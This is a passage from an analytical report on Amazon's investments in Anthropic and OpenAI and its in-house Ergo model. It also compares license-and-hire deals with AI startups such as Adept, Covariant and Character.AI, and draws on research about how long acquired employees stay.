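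Both kinds of gain raised Amazon's profits in early 2026. In a filing quoted in Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026), Amazon recorded $4.5 billion from exchanging notes and $12.3 billion from repricing its Anthropic preferred stock. These noncash gains add up to the $16.8 billion of first-quarter income that The Next Web's *Amazon’s best quarter in years* attributed to Anthropic.

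Large gains can also make a later quarter look worse than it was. Amazon's operating income rose from $17.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $28.1 billion a year later. But its net income fell slightly, mainly because the 2025 quarter had included $9.5 billion of gains on Anthropic.

The valuations were rough before the shares began trading. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, calculated that on September 30 Amazon valued its notes at about $79 per Anthropic share and its preferred stock at about $56. Anthropic valued the same notes at $15.7 billion less than Amazon did. Anthropic has to value the notes because it owes them, so a rise in its share price increases its reported losses. Most of its $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026 came from such revaluations.

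The gains don't pay for data centers unless Amazon sells shares, and it has said it is holding them. Meanwhile, in the year to September 2026, Amazon spent $42.4 billion more on property and equipment than its operations generated in cash.

### Is Amazon buying its own revenue?

Critics call deals like this circular. The Decoder described how infrastructure companies give money to AI developers, which spend it on infrastructure from the same companies. If Amazon invests $5 billion and Anthropic spends it all on AWS, AWS reports $5 billion of sales although no outside customer has paid anything. Investors who see AWS growing by 39% a year may overestimate the demand for its services.

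The contracts partly support the critics. They tie Amazon's further funding to units of computing capacity, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic redacted the numbers, but Amazon's money seems to become available as the computing deal progresses.

The best reply is that Amazon will invest at most $33 billion under the current terms, while Anthropic owes it at least $110 billion, so at least $77 billion has to come from other sources.

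Anthropic could pay much of its Amazon bill with money from customers, and it was not relying on Amazon's investment to do so. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. A year later those costs were 55% of its $16.3 billion revenue, or about $9 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

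This reply is more convincing for the present than for the next ten years. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about 25 times its annualized revenue in early 2026. Anthropic can meet them only if its sales keep growing very fast. Some of its other suppliers are also financing it. Broadcom, for instance, agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of cash for renting chips, which is closer to truly circular financing than anything in the Amazon deal.

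A bigger worry for Amazon is that it could lose in several ways at once. If demand for Claude collapsed, Anthropic's shares would fall and it might be unable to pay for its computing, which would leave Amazon with a large amount of unused equipment. A promise to pay "regardless of actual usage" would not help if Anthropic lacked the money. Amazon could rent the chips to someone else if they were still scarce, but a collapse in demand for one leading model might well be part of a wider slump.

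### The same approach with OpenAI

Amazon has also made a similar deal with OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. In November 2025 OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract for computing from AWS. About three months later Amazon committed $50 billion to a funding round that valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money, Quartz (2026) reported. The $50 billion is more than Amazon has invested in or promised to Anthropic.

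OpenAI's purchases have grown too. In its first-quarter results, Amazon announced that OpenAI would use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, starting in 2027. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $248 billion of contracts between Amazon and the two labs. Subtracting Anthropic's $110 billion leaves about $138 billion for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is less certain, because the tracker counts some contracts at their maximum value and most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms.

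By October 2026, Bedrock offered several OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, alongside the newest Claude models. AWS was also testing an agent-building service that runs on OpenAI's technology. Amazon therefore had two suppliers of leading models before it released Ergo, and both matter when assessing its case for building its own.

### Which models does Amazon use itself?

Amazon has relied on Claude for some of the work that Ergo is meant to do. In April 2026 it listed three products it sells that use Claude: Kiro for writing software, Quick for office work and Connect for customer service. It also said that its own developers and engineers could build with Claude, though that doesn't show how much they use it.

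Amazon introduced Alexa+ in early 2025 using both its own Nova models and Anthropic's Claude, then added Nova Sonic for speech. It is unclear how Alexa+ divides work between Nova and Claude today. AWS also used Nova 2 Lite in Transform.

These examples suggest that Amazon picks models product by product. It has used its own models for speech and for cheap, frequent tasks, and Claude for coding and complex office work. Ergo could change this, but the April list came seven months before Ergo's release, so the list can't show whether Amazon will switch.

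### What an in-house model gives Amazon

Amazon keeps everything customers pay for its own model, Ergo, but also bears the whole cost of developing it. When it sells Claude, it keeps only a fee, though it also receives payments for computing and a share of any increase in Anthropic's value. Ergo's low price should attract customers who would not pay for Claude anyway.

If Ergo takes customers from Claude, Amazon's stake loses some value. At 14.6% ownership, Amazon would lose about 15 cents for each dollar of profit Anthropic lost, or 24 cents if Amazon converts all its notes. It would also lose some fees and perhaps some computing sales. But Amazon would keep the full dollar if Ergo earned it instead, so the stake is not a strong reason for Amazon to hold its own model back. Google has made the same choice on a larger scale. It owned 13.4% of Anthropic after the offering and still sells Gemini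 to many of the same customers.

A second benefit is bargaining power. Amazon and Anthropic have to agree on fees and on how much capacity Claude gets, and either will get better terms if it can credibly turn to someone else. Ergo gives Amazon this leverage only for simpler work, because it is far behind Claude on long tasks. For the hardest work, OpenAI's models are a much more credible alternative.

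Anthropic also has alternatives to Amazon. It sells Claude through Google and Microsoft, and it has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033. That is more than it has committed to Amazon, and over a shorter period. By AIStockWire's count, Amazon has only about 16% of Anthropic's signed computing contracts. Amazon therefore can't assume its early investment will win it good terms.

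A better reason for Amazon to build its own model is to protect itself against depending on Anthropic. The $110 billion contract obliges Anthropic to pay for computing, but that is different from offering its best models on Bedrock at an attractive price. Anthropic can also end the contract if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. And Anthropic competes with some of the Amazon products that depend on it, such as Kiro, a coding tool that runs partly on Claude and competes with Anthropic's Claude Code.

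If Anthropic withdrew its models or raised its prices, Amazon could move some of this work to Ergo. The results would be worse on difficult tasks, but the products would keep running. Amazon had to start on a replacement before any dispute, because training a good model takes many months and Amazon's first few were well behind.

Amazon could get some of this protection without building a model. OpenAI could replace Anthropic in many products, and AWS already offers open-weight models such as Kimi K3, which nobody can withdraw once AWS has a copy. An in-house model is still safer if OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict access or raise prices at the same time, or if customers refuse to use a Chinese model, as many in government or regulated industries may.

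Amazon can also use its own model to test and improve its chips, but it needs this less because Anthropic already does much the same job. Anthropic's engineers talk to Amazon's chip designers almost daily about matters ranging from small optimizations to the design of future Trainium chips. Anthropic also trains much larger and better models than Ergo, so it finds problems that Amazon's team might not.

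But Anthropic has reasons to be careful about what it shares. It warned in its prospectus, as quoted by Lichtenberg, that the cloud companies might learn about its operations in ways that help their competing efforts. Amazon's own researchers have no such conflict, as their joint work on Ergo and Trainium3SR showed. Anthropic can also move work to Google's chips if Trainium disappoints, whereas Amazon's team has a strong reason to make Trainium work.

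### Competing with its own customers for chips

The main argument against an in-house model is that Amazon is paying for something its partners already do better. Amazon has not published a budget for Frontier Model Research, but the $9 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in six months gives a rough upper limit, since it covers several leading models and serving a huge number of customers.

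Chips are a more serious constraint than money. Andy Jassy told investors in the summer that Amazon would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026, according to D'Innocenzio's (2026) Associated Press report, *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*. The shortage raises the cost of training a model. Using idle chips would cost Amazon little more than electricity, but when customers are waiting for those chips, Amazon also gives up the full rent. Using computing that would have brought in $1 billion then costs Amazon nearly $1 billion in profit, because it has already paid for the chips and the building.

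Anthropic and OpenAI alone have agreements for up to 7 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, and both would notice if Amazon put its own model first. Anthropic warned investors that its cloud providers might favor their own needs or those of competitors they had invested in. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such partnerships when she chaired the FTC, told Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about. If Amazon delayed its partners' chips to train a successor to Ergo, it could push billions of dollars of business toward Google. Amazon therefore has good reason to keep its own training runs fairly small, which will make it harder to catch up with the leading models.

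### How large is the effort beside Amazon's other spending?

Amazon expects capital spending of about $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025. Its February plan was $200 billion, and it raised the figure in July, mainly because memory chips had become more expensive. The total includes robots and satellites, but most of it is for AI.

| Item | Amount | Compared with 2026 capital spending |
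|---|---|---|
| Amazon's investment in Anthropic so far | $18 billion | 8% |
| The most it has agreed to invest in Anthropic | $33 billion | 15% |
| Its commitment to OpenAI | $50 billion | 23% |
| Anthropic's average yearly spending on AWS | $11 billion | 5% |
| Anthropic's computing costs at the pace of early 2026 | $18 billion a year | 8% |

Amazon will therefore spend as much on buildings and equipment in an average month of 2026 as it has invested in Anthropic in three years. Even if Frontier Model Research used as much computing as Anthropic did in early 2026, the cost would equal about 8% of Amazon's capital spending for the year. The real figure is probably much lower, because Ergo has far fewer users and Amazon is training fewer models.

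Most of the $220 billion also doesn't depend on Ergo's success, because Amazon can use the same data centers to run other developers' models. This is why it can afford to invest in Anthropic while competing with it.

Amazon's choice makes most sense as insurance that also brings in some sales. The insurance is worth having because so much of AWS's AI business depends on two companies that Amazon does not control. For this purpose, Ergo only has to be good enough to take over a large part of the work, not the best model available. The most useful sign will be whether Amazon moves even the routine tasks in Kiro and Quick from Claude to Ergo. That would show that Amazon trusts its own model with paying customers, and would make its threat to do without a partner more believable.

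## How have other labs built by hiring a startup's team fared?

Amazon's AGI Lab lasted about 19 months, and most of the Adept co-founders it started with left before it closed. Several other large companies built AI teams in 2024 and 2025 by hiring a startup's leaders. Some of those teams later produced important models or products. The startups they left behind have mostly done worse, and one, Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

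Four questions help in comparing the deals:

- Did the hired leaders stay?
- Did the team ship something that lasted?
- What happened to the startup left behind?
- What did its investors and remaining staff receive?

A deal to hire a startup's team may bring the buyer the researcher it wanted and still ruin the startup, or it may pay investors well and bring the buyer very little.

### Inflection, Scale AI and Windsurf

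Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024 to work on consumer AI. Inflection co-founder Mustafa Suleyman became head of a new division, Microsoft AI. In August 2025, 17 months after the hiring, the division was still under Suleyman and released MAI-1-preview, a large language model it trained itself. Microsoft's Copilot assistant still relied heavily on OpenAI's models at the time. Inflection paid off its investors with Microsoft's money and turned to selling AI to businesses.

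In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares the data that developers use to train models. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its AI work. Scale passed the money on to its shareholders, including employees who held vested shares. But Google and OpenAI, which compete with Meta, cut back their business with Scale, and in July 2025 Scale laid off about 200 people, or 14% of its staff.

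Meta's new AI division has since built the Muse models. Meta introduced the most capable of them, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, in October 2026. In November, Artificial Analysis scored Muse Wonder at 44 on its Intelligence Index, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Meta therefore has serious models, but not leading ones. It also hired many researchers from OpenAI, Google and elsewhere in 2025, so it is hard to tell from the Muse models what the people from Scale contributed.

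Google's $2.4 billion deal with the coding startup Windsurf, in July 2025, led to a product faster. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, its co-founder Douglas Chen and some of its engineers. In November it released Antigravity, a coding tool that the former Windsurf team helped build. Cognition, another maker of coding agents, bought the rest of Windsurf within days of the Google deal. Many of the employees Google had not hired stood to gain little from its payment, but Cognition promised that all of them would benefit financially from its own purchase. About three weeks later, Cognition laid off 30 of them and offered the other 200 or so money to leave.

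### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI runs a service where people chat with AI characters. Google paid it $2.7 billion for a technology license in 2024, according to AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process* (2026). As part of the deal, Google rehired the startup's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had left Google in 2021. Shazeer had helped invent the transformer, and Google soon made him a technical lead of Gemini. Character.AI reportedly used the money to buy out its investors at a $2.5 billion valuation, two and a half times its valuation a year earlier.

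The company that remained lasted 26 months before filing for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, according to the court notice in Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes or sells its assets. AiSeek reported that Character.AI estimated its assets and debts at $50 million to $100 million each.

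Disney first offered $20 million for some of Character.AI's intellectual property. A newly formed company called Smirks and Pangs then offered $10 million for the consumer app and its user data. Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge made Character.AI reveal that a New York investment firm called Octave Advisors was behind this bidder. Attorneys general from 42 states tried to block the sale, saying the data included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belonged to minors.

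The auction took place at the start of December. Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid of over $32 million, and that Disney got a non-exclusive license and certain legal claims for $20 million. Smirks and Pangs plans to keep the service running, and Character.AI says the buyer won't receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The court still has to approve both sales at a hearing scheduled for December 7 and 8.

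Together the two bids come to about $52 million, or 2% of what Google paid for its license and the founders' return. Only $24.7 million of the bid for the platform is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Adding Disney's $20 million gives about $45 million, which is less than the lowest estimate of the company's debts. Creditors are paid before shareholders in a bankruptcy, so anyone who still held shares in October will probably get little or nothing.

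Besides losing its founders, the company had other serious problems that may have contributed to its bankruptcy. Families had sued it, alleging that its chatbots had pushed teenagers toward self-harm and suicide. The best-known case concerned a 14-year-old who died in February 2024, six months before the Google deal. The founders were still running the company then, so the deal did not create that liability. Losing them may have made it harder for the company to recover, for example by raising money or building a safer product.

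The lawsuits also show that a license-and-hire deal doesn't always protect the hiring company from a startup's problems. The families sued Google as well as Character.AI, and both companies agreed to settle in January 2026. Google still got what it had mainly wanted, which was to have Shazeer working on Gemini.

### The deal with Covariant

The closest comparison with Adept is Covariant, a startup that made AI models for warehouse robots. On August 30, 2024, nine weeks after the Adept announcement, Amazon said it had taken a non-exclusive license to Covariant's models and would hire three of its founders and about a quarter of its employees. The three founders, chief executive Peter Chen, chief technology officer Rocky Duan and chief scientist Pieter Abbeel, had all been researchers at OpenAI, according to GeekWire.

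Covariant's main model, RFM-1, lets a robot follow commands given as text or images, answer questions and ask for further instructions. Amazon could use such a model immediately. *Amazon Boosted by Covariant*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, noted that Covariant maintained hundreds of robots, while Amazon had more than 750,000. An improvement too small to matter to Covariant's customers could save Amazon a lot of money.

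Amazon did not announce a price. Fabbri's *Whistleblower Alleges Amazon's AI Licensing Deal Violated Antitrust Laws* relayed a Washington Post report on a complaint to the FTC that put the price at $380 million. Covariant had raised about $222 million and reached a valuation of $625 million, according to the company directory Komo (2026). If those figures are right, Amazon paid about 1.7 times what investors had put in, but only about 60% of that valuation. How the investors, the founders and the company divided the money is not public.

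| | Adept | Covariant |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | June 28, 2024 | August 30, 2024 |
| Business | Agents for office software | AI for warehouse robots |
| Customers at the time | Testing the product | Dozens |
| Money raised | About $415 million | About $222 million |
| Reported payment | About $440 million | $380 million |
| Staff who moved to Amazon | Probably about two thirds | About a quarter |
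| Where Amazon put them | A new agent team, later the AGI Lab | Its existing robotics division |
| Best-known leader in late 2026 | Luan left in February | Abbeel leads Frontier Model Research |

Covariant seems to have had a healthier start than Adept, keeping its existing customers and about three quarters of its staff. Ted Stinson, who had been chief operating officer, became chief executive, and co-founder Tianhao Zhang also stayed. But the whistleblower alleged that the agreement restricted Covariant's ability to sell its technology to others and had left it a "zombie" company. Amazon defended the deal as legal. Its license is non-exclusive, but the contract could still limit who else may buy a license or on what terms. Komo still listed Covariant in June 2026, with a smaller staff than before the deal, though a directory entry is weak evidence of how the business is doing.

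### Why did Abbeel's team survive when Luan's did not?

Amazon gave the Covariant group a clearer job than it gave Luan's. The Covariant group joined Fulfillment Technologies & Robotics, the division that runs Amazon's warehouse machines, where managers already had robots to improve and could measure the results. Luan's group had to invent a product, find customers for it and justify its budget while other companies' agents were improving quickly. Amazon also kept hiring in robotics. Its job advertisement *Applied Scientist, FAR (Frontier AI & Robotics)* describes a team that builds foundation models to help robots perceive and handle their surroundings.

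This may explain why the robotics work was easier to defend, but it can't explain Abbeel's rise, because his main work has shifted from robotics to language models. When the AGI Lab opened, he was an Amazon Scholar, a title for academics who work with the company alongside their university posts. A year later he was an Amazon Distinguished Scientist in charge of frontier model research.

Goldman reported that Jassy's stated reason for choosing Abbeel was his "deep expertise in generative AI and reinforcement learning". Yet on paper Luan had the better background for building a large language model. According to GeekWire, he had run research and engineering at OpenAI for three years and had led Google's large language model effort, so expertise alone doesn't explain the choice. Abbeel also had connections that help in recruiting researchers. He has taught at Berkeley for many years, and his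 former doctoral students include John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity.

Luan and Abbeel may also have wanted different things. Abbeel accepted a broader role at Amazon, whereas Luan turned one down to work on a single idea of his own.

Abbeel's success is also a poor measure of the Covariant deal as a whole. Amazon paid for robotics models and a robotics team, but Ergo is a text model. His promotion does not show whether Chen, Duan and the others stayed, or whether RFM-1 improved Amazon's warehouses. The deal brought in someone who turned out to be useful for a different job, which is a real benefit of hiring strong researchers, but Amazon could hardly have planned on it in August 2024.

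### The six deals compared

The table includes Adept. Where an entry has a date, it describes the position at that time.

| Deal | Hired leaders | What the team shipped | Startup left behind | Investors and remaining staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | Suleyman led Microsoft AI in 2025 | MAI-1-preview, 2025 | Turned to business customers | Investors paid off |
| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | Four of five co-founders gone by February 2026 | Nova Act, on sale in October 2026 | Kept about 20 staff; stopped pursuing general intelligence | Investors got roughly their money back |
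| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | Shazeer became a technical lead of Gemini | Work on Gemini | Bankrupt in October 2026 | Investors did well in 2024; later shareholders probably lose almost everything |
| Amazon and Covariant, August 2024 | Abbeel leads Frontier Model Research | Robotics results not public; Abbeel's new team built Ergo | Still listed in June 2026, with fewer staff | Division of the money not public |
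| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | Wang took charge of Meta's AI work in 2025 | Muse models, with many other hires | Lost large customers and cut 14% of staff in 2025 | Shareholders, including many staff, did very well |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | Mohan and Chen joined Google | Antigravity, 2025 | Sold to Cognition within days | Investors did well; many staff left or lost their jobs |

The buyers' results vary more than the startups'. All six startups lost their chief executive and, as far as is publicly known, none became a stronger independent company afterwards. Investors usually fared better than the company because they received their money at the start, regardless of what happened to it later.

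### How long do acquired employees stay?

Six famous deals can't show how often hired teams stay together. The best large study is by J. Daniel Kim of the Wharton School, who used US Census records to compare people who joined a company when it bought their startup with people the same company hired normally. The most detailed account is Kim's 2020 draft, *Organizational Mismatch*.

Kim studied high-tech startups less than ten years old that other companies bought between 1990 and 2011. The sample covers 3,700 purchases, 230,000 acquired workers and 1.6 million ordinary hires. He left out founders and the earliest employees because they may have had a say in the sale. He also left out people who stayed at the buyer for less than two quarters, so that workers the buyer dismissed immediately would not distort the results.

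For the main comparison, he matched each acquired worker with an ordinary hire of the same gender and similar age and earnings who had joined the same company in the same year. Both groups had worked elsewhere before. The difference between them therefore cannot come from some buyers being worse employers than others, or from acquired workers being newer to the company.

In the first year, 34% of acquired workers left, compared with 12% of ordinary hires. To have the same number of people after a year, a company would therefore need to acquire about a third more workers than it would hire in the ordinary way. Kim's estimates of the gap range from 8 to 22 percentage points, with smaller gaps over longer periods. Many of the acquired workers who disliked their new employer seem to have realized it quickly.

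Kim's explanation is that ordinary hires choose their employer, while acquired workers mostly don't. To test this, he estimated how much a company felt like a startup from where its earlier employees went when they left. If many had joined young companies, he counted the firm as having a strong affinity for startups. An acquired worker had a "mismatch" if the old employer scored higher than the new one.

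Mismatched acquired workers were roughly 50% more likely to leave in the first year than other acquired workers, measured against ordinary hires. By the third year the difference was about 140%. Mismatch made almost no difference to ordinary hires, who presumably knew what kind of company they were joining. This is good evidence for Kim's explanation, though workers who choose startups may also differ from others in ways the Census does not record.

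Kim also found that acquired workers in the top quarter of earners were especially likely to leave, but only after two years. He suggests that they may have waited for their shares to vest. Companies that bought many startups got better at keeping people. Departures averaged about 60%, and each earlier purchase was associated with a fall of 0.9 percentage points. These companies did not get better at avoiding startups whose cultures clashed with their own.

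The published version of the study, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, adds that the gap was smaller for workers who had been at the startup longer, for teams whose founders stayed together and for startups that the buyer kept as separate units. *The Challenge of Retaining Startup Talent After an Acquisition* (Kim, 2024) also lists founders' departures as a main factor in retention, along with forcing a startup to integrate or relocate. It reports that many people who leave start companies, some of which compete with the buyer.

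The consulting firm KPMG (2023) reached a similar conclusion from a much smaller sample of 19 technology companies whose sales were announced in 2020. Annual attrition rose from 32% to 36% in the two years before the announcement to 55% to 71% in the two years after. KPMG's comparison is weaker than Kim's because workers across the US quit at record rates in 2021 and 2022, so some of the increase would probably have happened without any acquisition.

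### Does this apply to AI researchers?

The study covers ordinary acquisitions, and its main explanation applies less well to a license-and-hire deal, in which each employee can refuse the job offer. Under Kim's theory, people who choose to move should be more likely to stay with their new employer. But employees may have little real choice, since those who refuse remain at a startup that is losing its leaders and most of its researchers.

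Other differences suggest more departures. AI researchers have had far better outside offers since 2024 than most technology workers had between 1990 and 2011, and in Kim's data the best-paid people were the most likely to leave. The Census records don't include job titles, so Kim could not separate researchers from sales staff. He also could not tell who resigned and who was fired, although people who left were no more likely to become unemployed if they had come from a startup than if they had not.

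Adept's hires did not leave unusually fast compared with the workers Kim studied. Amazon lost about a third of them in two years, while a third of Kim's acquired workers left within one. The comparison is rough because more of Amazon's hires may have left and Kim excluded founders. Without Adept's five founders, at least nine of the 35 hires left, or about a quarter.

The AGI Lab stood out for losing its leaders, not for losing staff in general. Amazon took some of the steps that Kim's results support by keeping the Adept group together in its own small lab, close to where Adept had worked. But three of the five founders left within about a year, which removed one of the conditions under which acquired teams tend to last.

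Their destinations fit Kim's idea of mismatch only loosely. Three of the four went to Meta or Databricks, which are also large companies. If they had left mainly because Amazon was too large and slow, most of them should have gone to startups. Better pay or more interesting work would explain those three moves at least as well. Only Luan, who left to start something new, resembled the people in Kim's research who go on to found companies.

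### Do these deals fail?

The companies that hired startups' teams wanted different things, which is partly why the AGI Lab's closure and Character.AI's bankruptcy aren't enough to show that the approach doesn't work. Google wanted particular researchers for Gemini and got them, regardless of what happened to Character.AI. Microsoft wanted to become less dependent on OpenAI, which takes many years. Meta wanted to rebuild its whole AI effort, and its deal with Scale was only one part of a much larger hiring campaign.

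A buyer may also gain by keeping a startup's team away from rivals. In *Startup Acquisitions*, Benkert, Letina and Liu (2023) model companies that hire a team for this reason, even when it would not otherwise be worth the cost. They call this talent hoarding and find that it can harm consumers and make the hired workers' jobs less secure. If a buyer had that motive, a later layoff would not mean the deal had failed, because the deal would already have kept the team from a competitor. That motive fits Adept poorly, however, since Amazon put the team to work and two of the founders ended up at Meta anyway.

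A team can also repay its cost before it leaves. Amazon spent roughly $440 million on the Adept deal, or about $11 million for each person who moved. That is a lot for a group that lost its leader after 20 months, but it is only 0.2% of the $220 billion that Amazon expects to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026. If the team's work had made that spending 1% more effective, Amazon would have gained $2.2 billion, five times what it paid. No public evidence shows such a gain, and Nova Act's sales are not public. Outsiders can't tell from the lab's closure whether the deal was worth the money.

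The startups might have done badly without these deals too. Adept would have had to keep raising money, and Character.AI would have faced the same lawsuits. Most young companies with expensive research and little revenue eventually sell themselves, shrink or close. A fair test would compare these six with similar AI startups that turned down such offers, but few exist, and they differ in many other ways.

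Six deals are also too few to establish a failure rate, even with an agreed definition of failure. If 39% of such deals failed in the long run, all six would still succeed about one time in 20. The six deals were not independent either, since Amazon and Google each made two of them and all took place during the same boom in AI investment. A downturn could change several of the results at once.
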